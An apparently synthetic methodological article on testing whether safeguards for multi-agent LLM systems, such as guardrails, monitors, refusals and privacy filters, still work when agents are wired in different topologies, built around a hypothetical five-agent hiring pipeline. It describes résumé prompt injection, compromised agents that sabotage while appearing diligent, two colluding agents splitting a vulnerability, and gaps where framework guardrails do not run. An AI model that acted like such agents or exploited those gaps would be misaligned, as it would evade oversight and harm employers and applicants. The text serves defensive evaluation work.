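# Testing whether safeguards for AI agents still work when the agents are connected differently

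## Agent topologies and the safeguards tested in them

An AI agent is a language model that has a role, and often tools and a memory, and acts in several steps. It reads its instructions, takes an action such as a web search, and uses the result to decide what to do next. A multi-agent system connects two or more agents, each with some information of its own, through messages or a shared workspace. Developers build such systems to divide long jobs among specialists or to let several models argue about one answer. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can message which others.

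Developers also build safeguards into these systems, ranging from a model's own refusals to filters on outgoing messages. They usually test a safeguard in one topology and may then rely on it in another, where the test result may not hold.

Hiring is a convenient case because researchers have already built hiring systems in several topologies. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how biased messages spread between agents, lists a supervisor over a recruiter agent and a mentor agent, a line of four agents that screen résumés, a mesh for interviews, and a fully connected group that evaluates résumés together.

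Suppose an employer runs each job application through five agents. An intake agent extracts the facts, a skills agent compares them with the job description, a references agent checks past employment, and a compliance agent looks for breaches of employment law. A hiring agent recommends an interview or a rejection.

### Connecting the five agents

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, treats a topology as a directed graph, in which a link from one agent to another means the first can send information to the second. A two-way conversation therefore needs two links.

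In a star, the hiring agent assigns work to the other four agents and collects their results, and those four never communicate directly. In a chain, the work passes from intake to skills to references to compliance to hiring, and each agent receives only its predecessor's output. A ring is a chain with an added link from the hiring agent back to the intake agent, which can then revise its first view. In a tree, the skills and compliance agents might report to the hiring agent while the intake and references agents report to the skills agent, so a doubt about a reference reaches the hiring agent only if the skills agent passes it on.

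When the system is fully connected, each agent receives messages from the other four. A mesh consists of peers without a coordinator, but studies use the term differently. In the mesh of Chataigner and colleagues, each of five agents receives responses from three others. In *ORBIT*, a software framework for safety tests of multi-agent systems (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a mesh is four browser specialists that take turns or delegate to one another.

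"Chain" is also an unreliable label. In *COOP²*, a 2026 study of cooperation between agents, each speaker in a chain broadcasts to all the agents that follow. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) likewise gives each agent every earlier answer. The fifth agent in such a chain sees four answers instead of the one it would see in a strict chain. Stars vary too. *Topology Matters* (2025) separates a pure star from a star with an outer ring, whose links let the outer agents bypass the hub.

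These patterns don't determine how much of the original application each agent can see. An employer could give the full file to all five agents in a chain, or only to the intake agent.

Some topologies are far more common than others in particular uses. *ST-EVO* (2026) classes MetaGPT and ChatDev, two frameworks for software development, as chains, and the general framework AutoGen as a star. In debate, where agents criticise each other's answers, Motger and colleagues classed 72.2% of 151 designs as fully connected, including simple two-agent debates. They attribute this to convention, since few researchers had compared the alternatives systematically.

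### Links, schedule and final decision

Chataigner and colleagues define a system by its graph of links, the schedule on which agents act, and the aggregation rule, which turns the agents' outputs into one final answer. *G-Safeguard*, an earlier paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses much the same division and lists three common aggregation rules: a majority vote, a summary by one agent, or the last output.

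The table sets out the five systems that Chataigner and colleagues tested, each with five agents. They call the ring a "cycle".

| Topology | One-way links | Order in which agents act | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | One after another | Last agent |
| Ring | 5 | One after another, then the first again | First agent, on its second turn |
| Star | 8 | Centre, then the other four, then centre | Central agent |
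| Mesh | 15 | All at once, for three rounds | Majority vote |
| Fully connected | 20 | All at once, for three rounds | Majority vote |

Two systems with the same graph can differ in when the agents speak and how they reach a decision. In the fully connected version of the hiring system, all five agents could judge the applicant independently, revise their views twice after reading the others', and then vote. Or they could speak in turn, with the hiring agent going last and making the final decision. If the skills, references and compliance agents end up in favour of an interview and the other two against, the first system invites the applicant, but the second may not.

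The schedule itself matters because it determines whether the other agents have already formed a view when a mistaken remark from the intake agent reaches them. They have under the first arrangement but not under the second. Motger and colleagues note that early contributions can anchor later reasoning.

The same point complicates comparisons between topologies. Every system in the table that votes also has many links and acts in simultaneous rounds. Chataigner and colleagues report that injected bias changed more decisions in chains and rings than in meshes and fully connected systems, but they are comparing whole systems, so the links alone may not account for the difference.

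### Where harm comes from

A malicious user asks the system for something harmful. For example, the employer might tell the five agents to find a pretext for rejecting every applicant over fifty. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, study this kind of attacker, who works only through instructions and ordinary tool outputs, without changing the models or the code.

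A compromised agent puts the attacker inside the system. The references agent might invent praise for one favoured applicant while doing the rest of its job properly. The compromised coding agent in ORBIT is similarly told to fix the assigned software fault well, as cover, while adding a security hole. Two compromised agents can also collude by making changes that create a vulnerability only in combination. In one of the framework's tests, the first agent moves file-reading code into a new function without its safety check, and the second calls that function without adding the check back.

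A corrupted message can do damage even when the agent sending it otherwise works properly. An applicant could hide an instruction in a résumé telling any AI reader to award top marks, and the intake agent could copy it into its summary. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Chataigner and colleagues corrupt messages more directly, by replacing one agent's response with a prepared biased one and then letting the agent continue normally. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that other agents can forward, summarise and amplify such a message, or store it in shared memory, where it may take effect much later.

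Harm also occurs without an attacker. The references agent may confuse two companies with similar names. Or an applicant may tell the compliance agent about a disability to request an adjustment, and the compliance agent may mention it to the skills agent. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, study this second kind of failure, over-disclosure, in which an agent with a right to the information passes it to one without that right.

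### Five kinds of safeguard

A refusal is a model's decision to decline a request, and it depends on what is in that model's context. It stops only the work that would have passed through that model. Hagag and colleagues distinguish refusal during planning, before any work is delegated, from refusal during execution, when an agent declines a step that another agent has delegated to it. Refusal does little to prevent over-disclosure, because nobody has made a harmful request.

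Guardrails and monitors operate outside the agent. A guardrail can block an input, an output or a tool call. A monitor reads messages or actions and raises an alarm, which in many systems triggers a block. The simplest monitor in ORBIT reads one message or tool call at a time, with no history, and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system blocks the action if the score is 0.5 or above. A second version, the guardian, also reads the agent's earlier messages. It keeps a separate log for each agent, so it is poorly suited to noticing an attack split between two agents.

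Some safeguards are other agents in the conversation, such as a reviewer, judge or debating opponent. Each reads what the topology delivers to it and can object, vote against a proposal or withhold approval, but how much it can prevent depends on its authority. In one customer-service design in ORBIT, a drafter acts freely while a reviewer audits each action and can order a correction afterwards. This helps more with a wrong booking than with an email that has already been sent.

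Detectors trained on graphs read the messages together with the pattern of links. After every round, Wang and colleagues convert each agent's messages into numbers and feed them, with the links, to a graph neural network, which combines information about each point in a graph with information about its neighbours. The network estimates how likely each agent is to be under attack, and the system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, score each agent by the highest risk found among itself and the agents that send to it. Their system allows one rewrite of a suspicious answer before refusing it. They argue that filters that read messages in isolation cannot locate a compromised agent, though they are promoting an alternative to those filters.

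Privacy filters look for protected information and remove or disguise it. Blanket filters treat all sensitive values the same way, so they would hide the applicant's disability even from the compliance agent that needs to know about it. Ogundoyin and Ikram propose a filter that detects a sensitive value, checks whether the recipient may have it, and transforms it only if the recipient may not. This check requires the recipient's identity. Of the seven channels they examine, which include tool calls, logs and finished documents, only messages between agents and reads from shared memory identify a recipient.

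### Attack success, false alarms and AUROC

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their harmful goal. If 50 applicants plant hidden instructions and 6 get the top marks they asked for, the rate is 12%. Fifty attempts give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 24%.

The definition of a successful attack also varies. ORBIT counts an attack as successful if any one agent carries out a harmful action, so a system with more agents has more opportunities to fail. Hagag and colleagues record harmful actions separately from completed harmful tasks. In their browser tests, a single agent running GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful tasks and took some harmful action in a further 14%. Its attack success rate is therefore 10% if only completed tasks count, or 24% if any harmful action counts.

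The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which a safeguard raises an alarm. A case can be a single response or a whole application, and topology affects the rate per application because it changes the number of responses. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time. The chain in the table produces 5 responses per application, so about 5% of harmless applications trigger at least one false alarm. The fully connected system produces 15, which raises the figure to about 14%, although the monitor is equally accurate on each response.

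Both rates depend on the threshold at which a score becomes an alarm. AUROC, which does not require a threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two unsafe applications score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unsafe application scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 would still miss one of the two unsafe applications and raise one false alarm. A detector with a good AUROC therefore still needs a well-chosen threshold. Yu and colleagues set a limit on false alarms, then pick the threshold that catches the most unsafe cases within that limit.

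### What a result in one topology implies for another

A safeguard's effect in topology A is the attack success rate without the safeguard minus the rate with it, for the same attacks on the same system. Topology transfer is the question of what we can infer from that measurement about the safeguard's effect in topology B.

Whether a safeguard works as well in a new topology depends partly on which measure is compared. Suppose a guardrail cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 10% in a star and from 60% to 30% in a chain. The reduction is 30 percentage points in both, so an evaluator who looked only at the reduction would see no change. An evaluator who measured only the protected systems would conclude that the guardrail had weakened, because the attack success rate is three times as high in the chain.

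We can expect rewiring to change how well a safeguard works in some cases, because it can alter what reaches the safeguard or open a way around it. For example, a reviewer that used to read four reports may now read one summary. Deleting a poisoned message from the references agent cuts off its only route down a chain, but in a fully connected system, other agents may already have repeated the claim to the hiring agent.

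Other safeguards depend little on how the agents are connected. For example, a guardrail on the tool that sends rejection letters checks each proposed letter, whether a vote or a single agent produced it. If both setups produce similar letters, the guardrail's accuracy is unlikely to change.

Hagag and colleagues conclude that testing components individually cannot establish that a whole system is secure, because a model that refuses a harmful task alone may help with it as part of a team. Their experiments cover malicious users and the models' own refusals, but not monitors or guardrails. Whether those safeguards transfer between topologies needs separate evidence.

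## Recording how the agents are connected and where the checks run

A safeguard can fail in a new topology because it never runs there. An evaluator should therefore first graph the messages the agents exchange in practice, then mark every point where a safeguard runs.

### Declared and observed graphs

The declared graph comes from the code or configuration, which lists the agents and which others each may call. The observed graph comes from logs of real runs. These logs must record the full input to every model call, every read and write of shared memory, and every tool call with the name of the agent that made it. If text from the skills agent appears in the references agent's input, the observed graph has a link between them, even if the code declares none.

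Suppose the hiring system is a star with eight declared links. If the skills and references agents also keep notes in one applicant file, each can read what the other wrote, which adds two links that bypass the hiring agent. Tools can also connect agents. For example, the compliance agent might save a draft letter in the mail system, where the intake agent might later find it in a search.

Handoffs, in which one agent passes control of the conversation to another, also add links. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, the agent that takes over keeps the accumulated conversation history, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. Five agents that hand off in a line have four declared links, but with the full history they have ten, because each agent can read text from all its predecessors. A developer can filter the history at each handoff, so the evaluator should identify the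 links from the input that each model received.

Logs can also omit links. When one agent calls another as a tool, the log may show only a single tool call. Microsoft's *Agents as tools* describes each such delegation as a full agent invocation, in which the inner agent may call tools of its own, so the evaluator also needs the log of that inner run.

Some declared links go unused in a particular run. When the hiring agent decides not to consult the compliance agent about an application, a check attached to the compliance agent does nothing for that application. Recording how often each link is used, separately for ordinary runs and attacks, is useful because an attacker may be able to steer the work around a check.

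For each link and each action, the evaluator should note which safeguards read it, whether they can block it or only raise an alarm, and whether they finish before the action takes effect.

### Where guardrails run in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways to connect agents. After a handoff, the specialist controls the conversation and can answer the user directly. Alternatively, a manager can call specialists as tools, keep control and write the final answer itself.

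This choice affects which guardrails run. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. A tool guardrail covers only the function tools the developer has attached it to. OpenAI warns that agent-level guardrails "don't run everywhere" and advises developers who need to check every custom tool call to put the check next to the tool.

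Tool guardrails apply to function tools, which are functions that the developer writes. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the SDK's guardrails guide, lists several exemptions, including hosted tools, such as web search, and built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. Handoffs are also exempt, although they are presented to the model much like tools. A specialist agent used as a tool has no direct setting for tool guardrails either. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an older English edition, lists only the hosted and built-in tools, so an evaluator should record the SDK version and test the exemptions instead of relying on one copy of the guide.

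Human approval applies more widely. If a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the run pauses before the tool runs, even when the call comes after a handoff or from a specialist agent that another agent called as a tool.

By default, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the model, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time the guardrail trips. Developers can make the guardrail finish before the model starts, but this slows the response.

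### The same three guardrails in three systems

Suppose the employer writes an input guardrail that checks each application for hidden instructions, an output guardrail that checks each recommendation for discriminatory reasons, and a tool guardrail that checks each letter before it goes out. Each application takes three tool calls: a hosted web search and two custom functions, one that looks up past employment and one that sends the letter.

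A single agent receives the application and returns the recommendation. That makes two messages, and the guardrails read both.

In the manager system, the hiring agent receives the application, sends assignments to four specialists, gets four results back and writes the recommendation. The guardrails on the hiring agent read two of these ten messages.

The handoff chain has six messages: the application, four handoffs and the recommendation. If the developer attaches the guardrails to the intake agent, the input guardrail reads the application, but the output guardrail never runs, because the hiring agent writes the final answer.

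Copying the input and output guardrails to all five agents helps far less in the chain than in the manager system. In the chain, the SDK still runs only the intake agent's input guardrail and the hiring agent's output guardrail. In the manager system, each specialist starts its own run, according to OpenAI's *도구*, the Korean edition of the SDK's tools guide. The specialist is both the first and the last agent in that run, so its guardrails should check its assignment and its result. This is inferred from two sets of rules, so the evaluator should confirm it in a test run.

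| System | Messages | Read with guardrails on one agent | Read with guardrails on every agent | Tool calls checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Manager with four specialists as tools | 10 | 2 (on the manager) | 10, if the inner runs apply them | 1 of 3 |
| Five-agent handoff chain | 6 | 1 (on the first agent) | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The letter guardrail has the same coverage in all three systems because it is attached to the tool. The developer could add a guardrail to the employment lookup but not to the web search.

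These counts measure how many messages the guardrails check, not how well they prevent harm. The manager system's output guardrail checks every recommendation, and it may catch a mistake that began in an unchecked message. Unchecked messages matter most when the harm is done before the final answer or leaves no trace in it. If the compliance agent's result mentions the applicant's disability and the hiring agent copies it into the skills agent's assignment, the hiring agent has already disclosed the disability, and the recommendation may look normal. The input guardrail also misses hidden instructions in a web page, because the page enters through the search tool after the guardrail has checked the application.

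The chain can also end early. If the compliance agent answers the user instead of handing off, the hiring agent's output guardrail doesn't run. The developer can avoid this by attaching the guardrail to the runner, the component that executes the whole run. The guardrail then applies to the final output no matter which agent writes it. However, it may not apply to a specialist that serves as a tool, because the specialist runs under a new runner with default settings unless the developer passes settings to it.

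The default timing could distort a comparison between these systems. A single agent might send a letter in its first step, while the input guardrail is still checking the application. The chain makes four handoffs before the hiring agent can send anything, which gives the guardrail more time to finish. An evaluator might conclude that the chain is safer, even though the difference would disappear if the guardrail had to finish before any agent started.

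To verify the map, the evaluator can place a harmless marker phrase in one message at a time and set every guardrail to trip on it. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, the SDK records the tool calls, handoffs and guardrail results for each run, so the evaluator can see which checks ran as well as which tripped.

### Checks on one agent and checks on the whole run

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers attach a check to one agent or to everything under a runner. A callback is code that runs at a set point, such as before a model call, and developers usually configure it on a single agent. A plugin packages callbacks and applies them to every agent, model call and tool call that the runner manages, according to Google's *Plugins*. With a plugin that screens model calls, the employer could rearrange the five hiring agents and still screen every call, as long as all five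 stay under that runner. With callbacks alone, a developer has to attach the check to each agent, as tRPC Group notes of a similar design in its own agent framework.

Plugins can still leave some steps unchecked. In Python, ADK runs plugins in the order the developer lists them and stops at the first one that returns a value, so a plugin that returns saved answers can prevent a safety plugin listed after it from running at that point. Another plugin, Tool Call Integrity, verifies a signature on a tool call before the tool runs, but not when the tool runs as a step of a fixed workflow. A tool could therefore lose this protection when a developer moves it from an agent into a workflow.

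Developers can attach the security filter in Google's *Cisco AI Defense* to one agent or to all agents in a runner, so a safeguard's name alone doesn't show which agents it covers either.

In LangChain, another widely used framework, developers attach guardrails to an agent when they create it. LangChain's *Guardrails* describes checks that run once at the start or end of each invocation, and others that run around model and tool calls. The guide deals with one agent at a time, so an evaluator should test whether the agents a guarded agent calls have the same protection.

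LangChain's filter for personal information checks user messages by default, but not the model's replies or tool results. If the employment lookup returns a former manager's email address, the filter leaves it in place unless the developer has switched on the check for tool results. The guide's sample keyword filter reads only the first message in the conversation, and only if that message is labelled as coming from a human. Whether it reads a task from another agent therefore depends on how the developer's code labels that task.

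NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes an add-on for LangChain that runs checks before and after every model call, including the steps between tool calls. An agent that makes four model calls gets eight checks instead of two, which creates more chances for a false alarm.

A single product may run some checks on agents and others on tools. OpenAI's Guardrails package runs its prompt injection check around each tool call and its other checks, such as those for personal information, at the agent's input and output. If specialist agents are added, the injection check could still cover every tool call while the personal information check misses most of the new messages.

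Because of these differences, comparing a star built in ADK with a chain built in the Agents SDK is a poor test of topology. The guardrails may cover different messages for reasons unrelated to how the agents are connected, and this could also affect how much private information leaks.

### Recovering the topology from logs

An evaluator may have a system's logs but no access to its code. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built a tool that recovers the topology from logs alone (*Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, October 2026). It sorts systems into four classes. In a layered system, work passes forward through stages, as in a chain. A centralised system has a hub, and a decentralised one consists of peers. In a shared message pool, agents read and write a common record.

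The tool first replaces the agents' names with neutral ones and selects the passages that best show who interacted with whom, cutting the log to about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). A language model then lists up to 24 relations between agents, such as giving orders, using another agent's work or reading from the pool, and cites passages as evidence for each. Fixed rules compare each relation with the cited passage. If too many fail, the model gets one chance to repair them, and a text search adds reads from the pool that the model missed. Finally, a language model uses only the table of relations to propose a class or abstain, and another set of fixed rules decides the final label.

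For a safeguard test, the relations are more useful than the label. The final rules give priority to reads from a shared pool, so they might label a star whose agents also share a file as a shared message pool. An evaluator needs to know about both routes. The cap of 24 relations is also a limitation, since a fully connected group of six agents has 30 one-way links.

Liu and colleagues tested the tool on 851 runs from three frameworks, and it recovered the declared class in 93.8% of them. They also built 408 runs in a single codebase with the same log format and agent names, so the tool couldn't recognise a topology by its framework. Its accuracy on those runs was 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

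| Topology | Accuracy in the single codebase |
|---|---|
| Centralised | 89.2% |
| Layered | 87.3% |
| Decentralised | 72.5% |
| Shared message pool | 56.9% |

The result for shared message pools is a problem for safety work, because a pool creates links that are easy to overlook.

Accuracy here means agreement with the declared graph. Most of the errors in the main set came from ChatDev, which declares a chain. The tool sometimes labelled ChatDev runs centralised when the first agent coordinated the others more than the specification suggested. The agents in those runs may really have worked as a star, so an evaluator should look into such a disagreement before treating it as an error.

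Researchers also disagree about declared graphs. *ST-EVO* classes MetaGPT as a chain, while Liu and colleagues class it as a shared message pool.

Liu and colleagues suggest recovering the topology once and reusing it for later runs, which saves money. This is reasonable when the code fixes the route. But when agents choose which other agents to call, the topology may change from one run to the next, particularly during an attack.

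### Failures typical of each topology

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the type of failure is independent of the topology. They used the 851 runs, which other researchers had already labelled with 14 types of failure, and compared the number of failures of each type in each topology with the number expected if topology made no difference. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the total gap between the two, was 409.9, with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰. They list 39 degrees of freedom, which is the number for four topologies, but the correct number for the three in this set is 26. Their p-value is consistent with 26, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion that failure type and topology are related.

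The association is clear, but its cause is uncertain because every layered run came from ChatDev, every centralised run from Magentic and every shared-pool run from MetaGPT. Differences in prompts, roles or tasks could produce the same pattern. The test also assumes independent observations, but one run can contribute several failures, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

In layered systems, agents more often withheld information or ignored what they received, so facts were lost before they reached the later stages. Centralised systems had more verification failures. Liu and colleagues attribute these to the hub's standard for finished work drifting away from its workers' standard.

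Systems with shared message pools had more departures from the specification, more inconsistencies, and more mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions. In one run, a reviewer asked for checks on interrupted file transfers. The tester could read the request in the pool but added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these were accepted in the next review.

In decentralised systems, peers confused their roles or waited for one another. The main set contains no decentralised runs, so this evidence comes from the single codebase and another set of 961 runs. The researchers deliberately introduced faults in most of these runs, so the pattern may partly reflect the faults they chose. They describe the patterns as qualitatively consistent across all three sets but report a test of independence only for the main one.

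Knowing the topology helped language models identify failures. Liu and colleagues gave the models the topology's name, its typical failure rates in 400 earlier runs and a short description of how such systems fail. They scored the models with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms and is averaged over the 14 failure types. A perfect score is 1. A smaller model improved from 0.173 to 0.350 on the main set, and a stronger one from 0.372 to 0.399. On the 961 runs with introduced faults, the gains were only 0.017 and 0.036. Some of the smaller model's gain on the main set may therefore come from knowing how often each framework fails in particular ways.

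Classifiers trained on the logs did poorly on an unfamiliar system. One that used features of the graph and the text scored 0.490 when trained on all three frameworks, but 0.226 on a framework left out of its training data. Because the topology changed along with the framework, this drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

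## Choosing topologies to compare and holding the rest constant

To test whether a safeguard still works in a different topology, an evaluator has to run the same system in several topologies while changing as little else as possible. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier comparisons of agent architectures because the prompts, tools or computing budgets also differed.

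### Four topologies

Suppose a supplier validated a message filter in a chain, and the employer runs its five hiring agents as a star. These are the first two topologies to test. Testing the chain shows whether the employer can reproduce the supplier's result. If the filter does badly there too, the star is not the cause, and the problem may be the employer's model, prompts or attacks. Testing the star shows how well the filter works in the topology the employer uses.

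The third topology should have a very different shape, because Liu and colleagues found that the typical failures tend to differ with the shape. A fully connected system contrasts usefully with both the chain and the star, since it has neither a fixed order nor a hub.

The fourth topology is a sparse random graph. The star has eight one-way links, so the evaluator could draw random graphs with the same number, in which every agent has a route to the hiring agent. If the filter works in the star but fails in these graphs, the number of links can't explain the difference. A single random graph may happen to resemble a chain, so drawing several is better.

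The agents should keep the same roles in the random graphs. *GoAgent* (2026), which proposes a method for designing topologies, uses a random topology as a baseline but also assigns the roles at random, so a poor result for that baseline could come from the topology or the roles.

### What changes along with the wiring

| Factor | How it can differ | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | A star may need an extra coordinator | Let one of the five agents coordinate |
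| Links | 4 in a chain of five, 20 when fully connected | Add random graphs with a matching number |
| Rounds | Peers may discuss for three rounds while a chain runs once | Vary the rounds within one topology |
| Model calls | More rounds mean more calls | Repeat the cheaper system |
| Aggregation rule | A vote or one agent's decision | Apply both rules to the logged answers |
| Task visibility | Only the first agent may see the full application | Give every agent the same view in each topology |
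| Roles | Specialists may replace generalists | Keep the same roles, tools and prompts |
| Memory | Agents may see one message or the whole history | Set one rule for what agents remember |
| Framework | Guardrails may run at different points | Build every version in one codebase |

Chataigner and colleagues controlled many of these factors. All their agents use the same model, do the same task and see the same information about each case. But the schedules differ, with 15 agent calls in the fully connected system, 6 each in the star and the ring, and 5 in the chain. Of these four, only the fully connected system decides by vote.

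A difference that looks like an effect of the links could therefore come from the extra calls, which let agents reconsider, or from the vote, which can outweigh one misled agent.

The instructions also differ, because the prompt tells the last agent in the chain that its decision is the system's final output but tells the voting agents nothing similar. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) has a similar problem. It uses the same framework, text length limits and five random seeds for every topology, and attributes the remaining differences solely to the interaction structure and the workload, even though each topology also adds its own text to the prompt. Some differences in wording are unavoidable, because agents need to know whom they can message. An evaluator can keep the wording as similar as possible, then run one topology with two versions of the wording to measure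 how much it affects the results.

The aggregation rule is easier to control. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* uses the agents' most common answer as the final answer in every topology. This makes the comparison cleaner but the chain less realistic, since a real chain would normally use the last agent's answer. If every agent gives an answer, the evaluator can log all five and calculate the result under both rules without more model calls.

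How agents' roles are divided can affect results more than how the agents are connected. Hagag and colleagues kept the star topology and changed only how roles and tools were divided among the agents, and the share of harmful browser tasks completed ranged from 3% to 38%. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) fixed the number of model calls at three and found that changing how the agents differed affected performance much more than changing the topology. Replacing agents that differed only in their prompts with specially trained ones raised the score by 12.1 points for one model and 7.9 for another. This study measured accuracy, but if a safeguard test introduced new specialists along with a new topology, the specialists' effect could likewise be mistaken for the topology's.

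Models outside the system also need to stay the same, including any that play the user or judge the results. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a single agent with a three-agent customer-service team. In one setting the two were tied, but replacing the model that played the customer gave the team a 10-point lead.

### Matching calls and tokens

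A system that makes more model calls has more chances both to detect an attack and to comply with it. The number of agents doesn't reliably indicate the number of calls. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), three agents make three calls when they work independently but six when they read one another's answers and answer again.

Extra model calls have misled researchers who study accuracy. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a fairer way to compare multi-agent systems with single models, re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. Against baselines that drew several answers from one model, such as a majority vote, 53 of these gains disappeared.

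Tokens can differ even more than calls, because agents have to read one another's messages. Suppose K agents talk for T rounds, and from the second round each reads the latest message from every other agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the system uses as many tokens as this number of separate, single-agent answers:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. For a fully connected system with five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, the total is 15 + 8 = 23. For a chain of five agents, the total is 5.8, because it makes five calls and four agents each read one message. The fully connected system makes three times as many calls but uses about four times as many tokens.

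Systems given the same resource limit can still use different amounts. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps across their architectures, but coordination overhead still ranged from 58% to 515% relative to a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording each system's reasoning tokens, total tokens, cost, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or checking programs.

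Yang and Shi used a stricter method, in which all the agents in a team share one token allowance per conversation. The allowance covers only the tokens the agents write. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a limit on tokens read and written combined would mostly have penalised the team for repeated prompts.

A tight token budget can make a system look safe because it runs out of tokens before it completes an attack. Yang and Shi's team of agents often failed by exhausting its budget or doing nothing. An evaluator should count such runs separately and repeat some of them without the limit. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) similarly reports results under two budgets, one that gives the team and the single agent equal calls and one that gives the team two to three times as much computation. The team had no clear advantage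 under either.

In the hiring test, cutting the fully connected system to five calls would remove the discussion. It is easier to run the chain three times and take a vote, which uses the same 15 calls as the fully connected system. If the safeguard then works equally well in both systems, the original difference probably came from repetition or voting rather than from how the agents are connected.

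Another control replaces the content of the messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave some agents placebo messages that did not match the task. In a test where each agent held different evidence, real debate scored below the placebo. In the hiring system, each agent could receive messages about another applicant, similar in length to the real ones. If the safeguard's performance barely changes, it depends little on the content of the messages.

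### Four controls

**The tasks should be the same in every topology.** Otherwise, one topology may get easier attacks. Each application should appear in every version of the system so the evaluator can compare results case by case. It also helps to match the random seeds, as Chataigner and colleagues did for their runs with and without bias. But Yang and Shi found that some hosted models ignore the seed, so matching seeds doesn't guarantee that the randomness is the same.

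**Each topology should also be run without the safeguard.** The safeguard's effect is the difference between the attack success rates with and without it. If few attacks succeed without it, that difference can't be large, and the evaluator needs stronger attacks.

Running each topology without the attack measures false alarms and shows whether the system can still do its job. In Hagag and colleagues' desktop tests, GPT-4o completed 2% of the harmless tasks as a single agent and none in any of the six star designs. The same systems completed between 2% and 9% of the harmful tasks. These rates may be low only because the agents were bad at using a desktop.

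The clean runs need repeating because language models can give different answers to the same input, and small differences grow over a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks with identical settings. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The runs still varied when the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, was set to zero.

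The variation can be much larger for individual decisions than for averages, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. Chataigner and colleagues compared every pair among five runs with no bias injected. For one model on a medical dataset, up to 39% of decisions differed between runs. They compared the same agents and rounds that they examined after an injection, which matters because some positions in a topology may vary more than others.

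### Where the fault starts

If an evaluator compromises only the references agent, the fault is at the edge of the star but in the middle of the chain. Any difference in results between the two could then reflect the agent's position instead of the topology as a whole.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of opinion change from the social sciences to show how large this effect could be. In each round, an agent's opinion becomes a weighted average of its initial belief, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions, except that the attacker's opinion never changes. The paper derives a formula for the attacker's share of the group's final average opinion.

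With five agents that give equal weight to their own beliefs and their neighbours' influence, and that treat all neighbours alike, the formula gives these shares:

| Attacker's position | Share of the final average opinion |
|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 60% |
| Any agent in a fully connected system | 36% |
| Outer agent in a star | 28% |

The attacker's own opinion accounts for 20 percentage points in each case. Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matched the behaviour of real language-model agents in both topologies. The star is therefore either the most or the least vulnerable of these arrangements, depending on which agent the attacker controls.

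In the hiring system, the evaluator could place the fault in the intake agent, the references agent and the hiring agent's first message. Keeping these three roles the same in every topology makes the comparison fair, and recording each agent's distance from the final decision helps to explain the results. The evaluator should not plant a fault in the final decision, since that attack would succeed in any topology. The evaluator should report the result for the worst position as well as the average, because a capable attacker would choose the worst one.

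### The size of the grid

Testing four topologies with the safeguard on and off, at three fault positions and on 100 tasks, takes 4 × 2 × 3 × 100 = 2,400 runs. Clean runs have no fault position, so one set of them adds 4 × 2 × 100 = 800 runs, and each repetition of that set adds another 800.

Some topologies need more agent calls than others. If the four topologies were the chain, ring, star and fully connected system from Chataigner and colleagues, the 2,400 runs would take 19,200 agent calls, including 9,000 for the fully connected system.

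A small screening round can reduce the number of combinations that need full testing. The evaluator first runs 20 tasks in each topology and fault position with the safeguard off, which takes 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 runs. If the attack works in only six of the 12 combinations, testing those six with the safeguard on and off, on 100 new tasks each, takes another 1,200 runs. The total is 1,440 runs, 40% fewer than the 2,400 needed to test all 12 combinations fully. The second round needs new tasks because a combination that looked bad in the first round may have looked that way partly by chance.

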